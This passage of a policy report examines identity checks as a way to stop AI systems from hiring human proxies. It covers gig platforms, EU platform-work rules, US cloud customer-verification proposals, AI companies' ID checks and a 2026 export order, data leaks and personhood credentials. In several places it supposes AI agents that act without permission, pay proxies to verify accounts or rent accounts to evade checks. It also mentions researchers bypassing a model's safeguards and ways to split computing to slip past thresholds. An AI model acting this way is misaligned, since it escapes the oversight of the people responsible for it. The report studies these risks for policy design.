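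The most useful warning signs in the guidance concern how people use an account, because identity documents may be genuine. But an honest freelancer who travels, shares a flat with another freelancer or logs in to a client's computer remotely will also trigger several of these signs, much as Mechanical Turk's rules caught the mother and son.

### Why a worker's face does not reveal an AI requester

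Even an error-free face check would pass an AI proxy who uses their own account. If a platform added selfie checks solely to catch AI proxies, almost none of the workers it turned away would be AI proxies.

The check could still hinder an AI system trying to earn money as a worker, because it could not easily supply a live face and would have to rent an account from someone who could. But rented accounts make the records less useful for tracing a harmful errand, because they may identify only an account owner who has never heard of the task, while the person who did it and the requester both remain unknown.

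### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, addresses several of the failures in Manjang's case. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

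Under such rules Manjang would have been entitled to a written explanation on 30 April and an answer to his challenge by the middle of May. The requirement for a human decision might have helped him less, since according to Uber human reviewers failed to recognise him. It is also unclear whether that requirement covers a block lasting a few minutes while a courier retakes a selfie.

The directive lets a platform compare a worker's selfie with their stored photo, but forbids it to identify a worker by searching a database of faces. A platform could keep out people already caught acting as AI proxies by comparing each applicant's face with those of everyone it has banned, though the directive appears to prohibit this. The EU has in effect accepted a weaker check to limit surveillance of workers.

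Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state missed the deadline, a courier there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber. The directive does not bind Britain, where Manjang works, because Britain has left the EU. It also does not protect people who do their tasks in Kenya on a Spanish account.

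## The US proposal to identify cloud customers

When a worker rents a server for an AI agent, the cloud provider may learn little more than an email address and a card number. The US government has been trying since 2021 to make providers find out more. Its plan targets foreign hackers, but many of the arguments for and against it would apply equally to a check aimed at AI systems.

### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

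On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of foreign customers. These providers rent out computing power, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. The department asked for public comment that September and received 21 comments. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added two duties. Providers would have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services also verified identities, and would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist hacking.

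The department set out its plan on 29 January 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau argued that foreign hackers rent American servers to steal data or attack infrastructure, then switch to new ones before investigators catch up. A court order served on a foreign reseller may turn up nothing if the reseller never asked who its customers were.

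The proposal covered far more than large data centres. It applied to free trials, rentals of whole machines, and virtual private servers, which are portions of a machine that cost a few dollars a month. It also covered proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. It excluded companies that only register domain names, because they provide no computing.

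Customers would have to supply a name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. Providers would also record the IP address, date and time of foreign customers' logins, and keep their records for two years after an account was closed or last used. A company would have to name anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. The department decided not to require national identity numbers, which it thought too burdensome. Providers could check documents or use other evidence, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, the same standard American banks apply.

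Each provider would have to decide when to refuse or close an account it could not verify, and what a legitimate customer who failed the check could do about it. It would also have to count its failed verifications and certify each year that it had done so. Those figures would give regulators a better starting point than they have for gig platforms, but would not show how many of the customers who failed were legitimate.

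### Why Americans would have to identify themselves

The Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers collect basic details from all prospective customers, since they can't otherwise tell which are foreign, but verify only the foreign ones. Because a foreign hacker could claim to be American, the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who says they are American. The law firm Akin Gump points out in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* that providers would have to identify the owners behind American accounts as well as foreign ones.

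If 900 new customers say they are American and one is lying, the provider has to test all 900 claims to find that one. If the test wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers, about nine of them will have to produce more evidence or go without a server. The test is also harder than it sounds because the rule defines a "U.S. person" to include anyone located in the United States as well as American citizens living abroad, so an Indian student in Ohio and an American in Berlin would both qualify.

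Once a provider had verified that everyone behind an account was American, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to that account. This would limit the burden on Americans, but it would also help an AI system that hired an American to open the account. The worker would pass the identity check, and the provider would have no further duty to check who was using the server.

### The proposal's status in late 2026

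The Commerce Department appears never to have finished the rule, which AGORA still lists as proposed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order after returning to office in January 2025 (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025). The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the duties concerning foreign resellers. The 2021 order was still in use that month, when Biden cited it in a message to Congress (White House, *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal with the National Emergency*, 2025). If the 2021 order still stands, the department could return to the identity check on foreign customers.

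A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 11 January, would order the department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers. Providers would also have to alert the intelligence agencies to customers with ties to certain foreign entities. The bill's drafters probably do not expect the 2024 proposal to take effect, since they would then have little need for the bill.

A broader bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has made more progress. It would let the department control remote use of advanced chips, much as it already controls their export. Two senators from each party introduced it in December, and the House passed its own version on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress at the end of July.

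The House version covers a use only if the department finds that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, infers that this version might not affect every cloud service. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the research group IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow. The Senate version would cover a company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not the same company training on a platform the provider manages.

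The sponsors of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which reached the House in June, describe it differently. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026), a press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, says the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report customers they suspect of misuse, which the law now generally forbids. In the same release, John Moolenaar, the other sponsor, promises that it will "require" the companies to verify their users' identities.

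The Commerce Department has meanwhile targeted large customers through the chips they use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule means much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres run by third parties abroad. Operators that want the chips will need to know who ultimately owns their biggest customers, but the rule gives them no reason to ask about customers who rent a small server.

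### How many customers a check would cover

Supporters of identity checks mostly worry about China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party have used cloud services to train AI models on American chips they are not allowed to buy. Controls on physical chips cannot prevent this, so FDD Action wants cloud providers to identify their customers.

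In *Oversight for Frontier AI Through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued on AI safety grounds for identity checks, record-keeping and reports on high-risk customers. The scheme would apply only to customers buying enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed so that it kept covering these developers and no one else. The government would then learn who was building such models, and a provider could cut off a dangerous customer at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after the sale.

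Such a threshold could be as high as the one in Biden's AI order, which provisionally set 10²⁶ calculations as the size of training run that providers would have to report. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Very few customers spend that much, whereas millions of people and businesses rent servers.

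| Customer | 2024 proposal | Check above 10²⁶ calculations | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American with a $5-a-month server | Gives details; the provider tests the claim to be American | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dissident abroad with the same server | Full identity check | Not covered | Not covered |
| American company training a leading model | Gives details; the provider tests the claim to be American | Full identity check | Not covered |
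| Chinese-owned company renting thousands of chips | Full identity check | Full identity check if it passes the threshold | The data centre needs a licence for its chips if the use is "significant" |
| American AI proxy with a $5-a-month server | Passes as American | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the three approaches would stop the AI proxy in the last row. A $5 server cannot train a leading model, but it can run a simple agent program that sends queries to a model hosted elsewhere. A high threshold therefore does little to prevent this kind of hiring, though it also does little harm to the public. Lowering it enough to cover the $5 server would subject the millions of other customers to identity checks, which the proxy would still pass.

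### Objections from customers and providers

People who publish anonymously have the most to lose from a rule as wide as the 2024 proposal. A reporter might rent a server to receive leaked files, and an exiled dissident might use one to run a news site for readers at home. The provider would keep their names on record, and someone could obtain them through a court order, a hack or a bribe. A dissident outside the United States would also count as a foreign customer and face the full check. The proposal would also have let the department restrict accounts for everyone in a country that was home to many hackers or to resellers who served them, after weighing the effect on legitimate business. Such a restriction would be de-risking by a government, and would cut off that country's dissidents too.

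*Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a comment from the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, objected on behalf of ordinary Americans who rent servers to store photos or run a private network. It warned that hackers could steal the personal data that thousands of providers would hold. It also predicted that most Americans would stop using domestic services. That seems unlikely, since the 2021 comments indicated that providers already normally ask for an email address and payment details.

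The same filing argued that the police can already get customer data with a warrant. But a warrant can only produce data that the provider has recorded, and the government complained that some providers and resellers record too little. The filing is more persuasive about a clause that let providers apply for an exemption from the identity check if they ran an approved programme against abuse. One factor in granting the exemption was "voluntary" cooperation with law enforcement, so a small firm hoping to avoid the paperwork might hand over more than the law required.

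The department's cost estimate ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It counted 25 main providers for the low figure and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, though it thought most of them would be unaffected. It could not put a value on the benefits, which was also a weakness in the case for reporting small cash transactions at the border.

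Small providers would find the check harder to afford. The department estimated that identifying a customer and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. For a firm that pays its staff $30 an hour and rents out servers at $5 a month, that is $10, or two months' revenue from the customer. A large provider could automate much of the work. The i2Coalition submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on behalf of web hosts, data centres and other firms, most of them small or medium-sized. The department refused to exempt small firms because attackers would then use them, but it would have let resellers adopt the procedures of the provider whose services they sold.

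Determined attackers might evade the checks anyway. Lu lists methods that Egan and Heim and industry commenters had identified, including using stolen documents or shell companies, buying access to a verified account, and splitting a large project into small ones. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF doubted that the rule would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts to stay hidden. A group that can take over a legitimate user's login may never need to open an account. ITIF also feared that the rule would draw money and attention away from work that finds attackers.

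The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that industry commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though most expected the rules to be a burden.

### Names, payments and usage figures

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents obtained a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no protected privacy interest in them, even though a federal law had required the banks to keep such records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials, but distinguished them from the content of the calls.

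Lu compares a cloud customer's payment details and usage figures to dialled phone numbers, because providers use this information in their ordinary business. On this view, the government could probably require providers to record who their customers are and how much computing power they buy. *Miller* supports that conclusion especially well, because the government had required the banks to keep the records it later obtained.

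It is a little less certain that the government could get detailed logs without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without one. The Supreme Court ruled that they had needed a warrant, because people can hardly live without a phone and it records their movements without their doing anything. The ruling left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. A two-year log of IP addresses and login times could also reveal roughly where a person has been, but lower courts have refused to protect IP addresses. One decision that Lu cites distinguished them from phone locations because a user has to do something to generate them.

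### Encrypted content

Data that customers store or process on a rented machine probably has stronger protection if they encrypt it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys. They also sell "confidential computing", which hides data from the provider even while the machine is processing it. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have not really handed it to anyone, just as a person who leaves a locked briefcase with a porter has not shared its contents.

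The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the government has always been free to translate. That was before the Supreme Court showed in *Carpenter* and similar cases that it would treat digital records differently from paper ones. Lu's view therefore seems more likely than Kerr's to prevail, but the court has not ruled on encrypted cloud data. Lower courts have also split on whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

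The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it also matters whether a provider searches by choice or because the government requires it. Federal law requires internet companies to report images of child abuse that they find but does not make them search for any, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search anyway are not acting for the government. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have complied with the amendment for the same reason, because providers had to report only the AI training they knew about. This may be too generous, because the proposal treated deliberately ignoring the facts as knowledge and required providers to describe the tools they used to detect such training.

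A law that ordered providers to screen the content of every customer's computations would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because providers would be searching on the government's behalf without a warrant or any suspicion of the particular customer. Of the cloud checks, task screening is therefore the least likely to survive in court, although it is the most likely to reveal what an AI system was doing. Providers also could not screen the computations of customers who used confidential computing.

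### Compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people or companies to say things, but under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it may require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if this is not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a customer's name, or the fact that a training run used a certain amount of computing power, would qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers probably would not. A duty to report customers who seemed to be acting for an AI system would raise the same difficulty, because the provider would have to guess the customer's purpose.

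Lu also argues that the government could not make providers write software to break their own encryption. Courts have accepted that code can be speech, and such an order would force a company that had promised its customers privacy to contradict itself. The issue arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but no court settled it because the FBI got into the phone another way. Other scholars reply that code which only makes a machine work is not expressive. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew its 1999 opinion, the best-known statement that code is speech. An order to build a way into every customer's data would probably still fail because it is so broad, but an order covering one suspect's data might not.

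### Anonymous speech

Customers could bring a First Amendment claim of their own. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It held that anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation and that Ohio could punish fraudulent leaflets directly.

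A rule on cloud customers would be easier for the government to defend than Ohio's. It would apply regardless of what a customer published, and customers would give their names to the provider instead of displaying them on their websites. The Supreme Court has also accepted some identity checks online. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, though mainly because the state was protecting children.

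A court would therefore probably uphold a basic identity check in general, but might exempt an American publisher who could show a real danger of reprisals. A dissident overseas would have a weaker claim, since foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the US Constitution. A check that applied only to $140 million or more of computing power would barely raise this issue, because publishing does not require that much.

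Constitutional limits of this kind do not stop a company from demanding identity documents on its own initiative, as some AI companies now do.

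## Identity and nationality checks on users of AI models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun asking some users of their AI models for a government ID and a selfie. These checks fall on the person who runs an AI agent, whereas gig platforms and banks check the people an agent might hire or pay. In June 2026, Anthropic received a government order that depended on its users' nationality, which it had no reliable way of knowing.

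### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began its identity checks in April 2025 with organisations that build software on its models. To use some of its most advanced models, an organisation had to supply an identity document from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now applies to certain models, products, features and programmes, and some of these also require a check on the user's business.

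Anthropic began checking the identity of some users with free and paid consumer accounts in April 2026, as Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may see a verification request when opening "certain capabilities" or during routine checks. It does not name the capabilities, so users cannot tell in advance what will lead to a request.

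Both companies use Persona, a firm that verifies identities for other businesses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Physical government ID, and a selfie on request | The same |
| Who holds the images | Persona | Persona; Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal |
| How long | Up to a year, according to Persona | Anthropic sets the limit, but its help page gives no figure |
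| After a failed check | The user keeps their existing access | The user can try again, then write to Anthropic |
| Appeal | Only if the user's notice offers one | A help form, and an appeal form for banned accounts |

The one-year figure comes from Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, whose emails the security researcher vmfunc published in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026). Song also said Persona doesn't let any customer keep data for more than three years.

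A user who fails OpenAI's check loses little, but may find a mistake hard to correct. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result and that it cannot give details of a decision. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and would not let the developer try again with a passport. One complaint is not enough to establish how common such failures are. Fatima and colleagues measured error rates but kept the suppliers anonymous, so their results cannot be tied to Persona.

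Anthropic offers more ways to correct a mistake, but users can prove who they are and still lose access, because the check can reveal a reason to close the account. What seems to be an earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed possible reasons for a ban after verification, including being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location.

### What the Commerce Department ordered in June

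Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, 2026). American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

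The US order was a licence requirement, though some accounts describe it as an order to verify identities. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic did that itself the same evening. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

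The identity check Anthropic had introduced in April would not have solved the problem. Only some users had completed it, and it accepted driving licences, which American states also issue to foreigners. Even a passport can be misleading, because export rules generally do not count a Canadian with a green card as a foreign person, although Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) says the order covered such people. The wording about exports to any country could also have covered an American using the model in Berlin, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and immigration status as well as their citizenship.

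Asking users to declare their nationality would have been quick but risky. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million of them were foreign and 99.9% answered honestly, the other 100,000 would still have gained access by lying, and each case could have counted as an unlicensed export. Disabling the models prevented this, but it also cut off every American entitled to use them.

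The banks that dropped remittance firms had a similar reason to refuse honest clients along with dishonest ones. But the banks could have paid to check each client, while Anthropic had no way to sort its users that evening. With several weeks' notice, it might have asked every user for documents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A firm facing such an order can therefore shut out people who have done nothing wrong or collect far more information about them.

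### How access returned

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over losing access to Fable 5. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Approving whole organisations avoided the need to check each employee's nationality, but that approach would not have worked for millions of individual subscribers.

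The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

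The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had an interest in saying so, but it named the models it had tested. If it was right, the order cut off every user for more than two weeks to block a capability that was available in other models.

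Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's return mentions no compulsory identity checks, and Tech Jacks Solutions could not substantiate reports that there would be any. The announcement instead describes better task screening by a new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When a request is flagged, the user is notified and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A programmer may therefore get a worse answer after a false alarm, but this is a much smaller loss than a closed account.

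In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This reduces privacy even for people who have never shown an identity document.

### The exposure at Persona

On 16 February 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers reported that Persona had left the readable source code of its website at a public address. Harris (2026), writing for Persona in *Post-incident review*, confirms this and says the company took the address down 24 minutes after its security team heard of the report. The 2,456 files contained front-end code, which runs in the user's browser, and they revealed how the system worked. Harris says they included no customer data, and vmfunc does not claim to have found any.

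The code listed 269 checks that Persona could perform, including comparing a selfie with photographs of politicians and searching news reports for links to terrorism. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Song's reply that these are options and a customer does not necessarily need them all. The code could not show which checks a particular customer had switched on.

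Some readers inferred that Persona worked for the US immigration agency ICE because the exposed address contained the word "onyx", also the name of a surveillance product ICE had used. The researchers had found no reference to ICE in the code, and Persona says an engineer named the system after a Pokémon.

Public internet records show that Persona had run a server called "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced identity checks on developers. It is harder to establish what the server did. Song wrote that it compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stored nothing and used no facial recognition. Persona later hired the security firm Trail of Bits to spend three engineering weeks examining its code. In *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* (2026), Song reports that the reviewers found no evidence against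 Persona's claims about its watchlist service. He concedes that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code, and that the reviewers saw no customer data.

According to Song's emails, more than 99% of the matches that Persona's systems find on lists of sanctioned people and political figures are wrong, an example of the base-rate problem. Just 20 entries account for over 40% of the errors. A person whose details resemble one of those entries may be falsely matched at every firm they try to join. The 99% figure covers Persona's customers in general, and Song did not explain what OpenAI did when a user matched.

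Persona offers its customers facial comparison to dismiss false matches. This may spare someone a long delay, but it means collecting biometric data to correct the check's own mistake. Song says OpenAI does not use this feature.

### Leaks of identity documents

A leak at the messaging service Discord may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, according to the company's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). An outside customer service firm had used the photos to review users' appeals of decisions about their age. The hackers claimed larger numbers, but Discord told The Record that these were false and part of an extortion attempt.

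The victims had handed over their documents to challenge a decision. A human reviewer often has to look at evidence in an appeal that an automatic check could have deleted at once, so a company that wants fair appeals has to keep some documents longer or let more staff see them. Anthropic limits this risk by leaving the images with Persona and viewing them there, but this makes Persona a more valuable target.

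A much larger case emerged in September 2026, but less of it is certain. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a criminal website was offering scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The seller supplied that figure, but it is consistent with a blank search, which returned roughly 11.5 million pages of about 15 results each. Brian Krebs, who runs the publication, searched for the licences of consenting friends and relatives and found nine. All nine people had travelled on or close to the dates stamped on their scans.

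Krebs inferred that the scans came from IDScan.net, a company that checks licences for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. Several of the people whose licences were scanned had rented cars from Hertz, which is listed as an IDScan.net customer, and the scans included infrared and ultraviolet images of the kind the company's equipment takes. The FBI opened an investigation into an apparent breach involving IDScan.net. *The IDScan data breach* (Frigo, 2026) reports that the company has since confirmed a security incident but not its scale.

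Stolen scans can also weaken other identity checks. People often prove their identity with a state licence when opening a line of credit, and a criminal with a good copy may pass a check that accepts uploaded images. OpenAI and Anthropic reject scans and photocopies, which should make it harder to pass their checks with stolen images. Stolen scans are more dangerous for people hiding from a violent partner, because a licence usually shows a face and a home address.

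*88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) covers incidents since 2011 counted by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software. Of the 88 breaches, 41 exposed documents, selfies or other biometric data. The total mixes serious leaks with minor ones, such as the Persona exposure. The count cannot be used to estimate the odds that a particular firm will lose a document, because nobody has counted the firms that kept theirs safe.

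### What the checks were for and whether they work

OpenAI said it introduced verification to reduce unsafe use of its models (Singh, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). Anthropic's stated reasons are preventing abuse, enforcing its usage policies and complying with the law. The consultancy Forrester expects Anthropic's check to deter hackers and make users' activity easier to track (*Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*). Developers on OpenAI's forum discussed whether the company wanted to stop rivals from copying its models by training on the models' answers, though one developer doubted it. The June order was about foreign military intelligence. None of these explanations mentions AI systems that hire people.

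There is very little evidence on whether the checks work. On their help pages, the companies do not say how many users they have checked, how many failed, or how many of those who failed had done anything wrong. An obvious way round the checks would be to buy a verified account, as people do on gig platforms. In *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, one forum user argues that anyone can get another person to verify for them and that the check mostly burdens honest developers, but this is an opinion and does not show how often people do this.

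OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person should slow resale, because a seller needs a new person for every account. One RentAHuman job offered $150 for a verified financial account, and at that price 20 accounts would cost $3,000. That might put off a petty fraudster but not a well-funded hacking group. The limit also affects honest people, such as a freelance developer with two clients who can verify only one of them.

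Forrester expects some users to move to AI companies that do not ask for identification, or to run a model on their own computers. No AI company checks people who run their own models, or the agents built on those models.

The checks would do little to stop an agent that acts without permission, even on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Such an agent may be running on the account of an honest business, which would pass them. To get a second account, the agent could pay an AI proxy to verify one with a genuine passport. Knowing the account holder's name would still help investigators afterwards, and it would let the AI company ban a person who keeps returning under new email addresses. This is useful against fraudsters, but a business whose agent has acted without permission usually has no reason to hide its name.

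## Checks designed to exclude fewer people

It is usually hard to prove that a stricter check caused honest people to lose a service. Banks that dropped remittance firms also had commercial reasons, and some suspended gig workers had broken a rule. An experiment with food rations in India gives better evidence because it randomized who faced the stricter check first.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

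Poor households in the Indian state of Jharkhand buy subsidised grain from licensed shops, and some shopkeepers illegally sell some of the grain on the open market. In 2016 the state began requiring customers to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint that a machine in the shop compared with Aadhaar, India's national biometric database. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The machines arrived earlier in some sub-districts, chosen at random.

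The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce theft. A fingerprint proves that a customer visited the shop, but it doesn't show whether she got her full ration or where the rest of the grain went. The average household received about as much as before, at slightly more cost and trouble. But benefits fell by about 10% for the roughly one quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand. The state checked customers even though shopkeepers did most of the stealing, much as gig platforms check workers when the danger comes from requesters.

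Theft fell in 2017, when the state began reconciling its records. It used the machines' data to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and sent that much less. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kg a month, records sales of 900 kg and illegally sells the other 100 kg. After ten months the records show 1,000 kg in stock, but the storeroom is empty. If the state then sends nothing, customers get nothing. The real cuts were usually less drastic, but shopkeepers passed part of them on to customers. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

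The state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reports that the researchers' sample survey found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, though some of those households may no longer have qualified for rations.

The evidence is strongest for the fingerprint check. Reconciliation was not randomised, so the researchers compared results before and after it began, and other changes could have affected those results. They attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the transition. If it had written off the old discrepancies first, customers would not have gone hungry because of thefts shopkeepers had committed months earlier.

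### People who have no documents

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered, so the number of adults is probably below 400 million. In sub-Saharan Africa about one adult in five has no identity document, and in Niger men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one. About 41% of adults without a document say they cannot buy a SIM card, which rules out most gig work even before a platform requires a selfie check.

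*Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) estimates that over 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, lack an identity they can use online. Many of them could pass a check that accepts a photographed passport, but not one that requires a government's digital ID. People who own a digital ID may also be unable to use it. In Vietnam, 70% of adults own one, but fewer than 20% have used it.

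### Accounts with low limits

A customer can open a tiered account with little proof of identity, but the bank limits what they can do with it until they provide more. In 2010 India created "small accounts" for people without the usual documents. An applicant gives the bank a photograph and signs, or leaves a thumbprint, in front of a bank officer. The account can hold up to 50,000 rupees (about $560 at 90 rupees to the dollar), receive up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,110) a year and pay out up to 10,000 rupees (about $110) a month.

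The limits replace some of the proof. A criminal who wanted to move $10,000 out in a month would need about 90 of these accounts, and somebody would have to visit a bank to open each one. A family that receives a little money and spends it on food might never notice the limits.

However, a worker paid 12,000 rupees a month would reach the yearly limit in the ninth month. The account also lasts only a year, or two if the holder can show they have applied for an identity document, so it postpones the stricter check instead of replacing it. Banks must also be willing to offer such accounts. FATF guidance now encourages simpler checks for low-risk customers, but South African banks had that option years ago and many did not use it.

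Low limits would do little against AI proxies who are paid small sums. A server at $5 a month fits easily within India's limits, as do most of the abusive jobs on RentAHuman. Limits on the number of jobs a requester can post would work better. A platform could let anyone with an email address post three jobs a day and ask for documents only from those who wanted to post more. This would slow mass fraud without affecting someone who needs a shelf put up, but it would not stop an agent that needed only one server.

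### Proving that one is a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove online that they are a person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to showing an identity document. The credential relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a human in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

Suppose Amina wants to post jobs on a gig platform. She first gets a credential from an issuer, such as a government office, which looks at her passport and checks that it has not already given her one. In one common design, her phone creates a secret number and the issuer signs it without seeing it. This is called a blind signature, and cryptographers compare it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside.

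When the platform asks Amina for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds a validly signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature. The platform can confirm that an issuer it trusts has accepted her as a person, but it does not receive her name, age or nationality.

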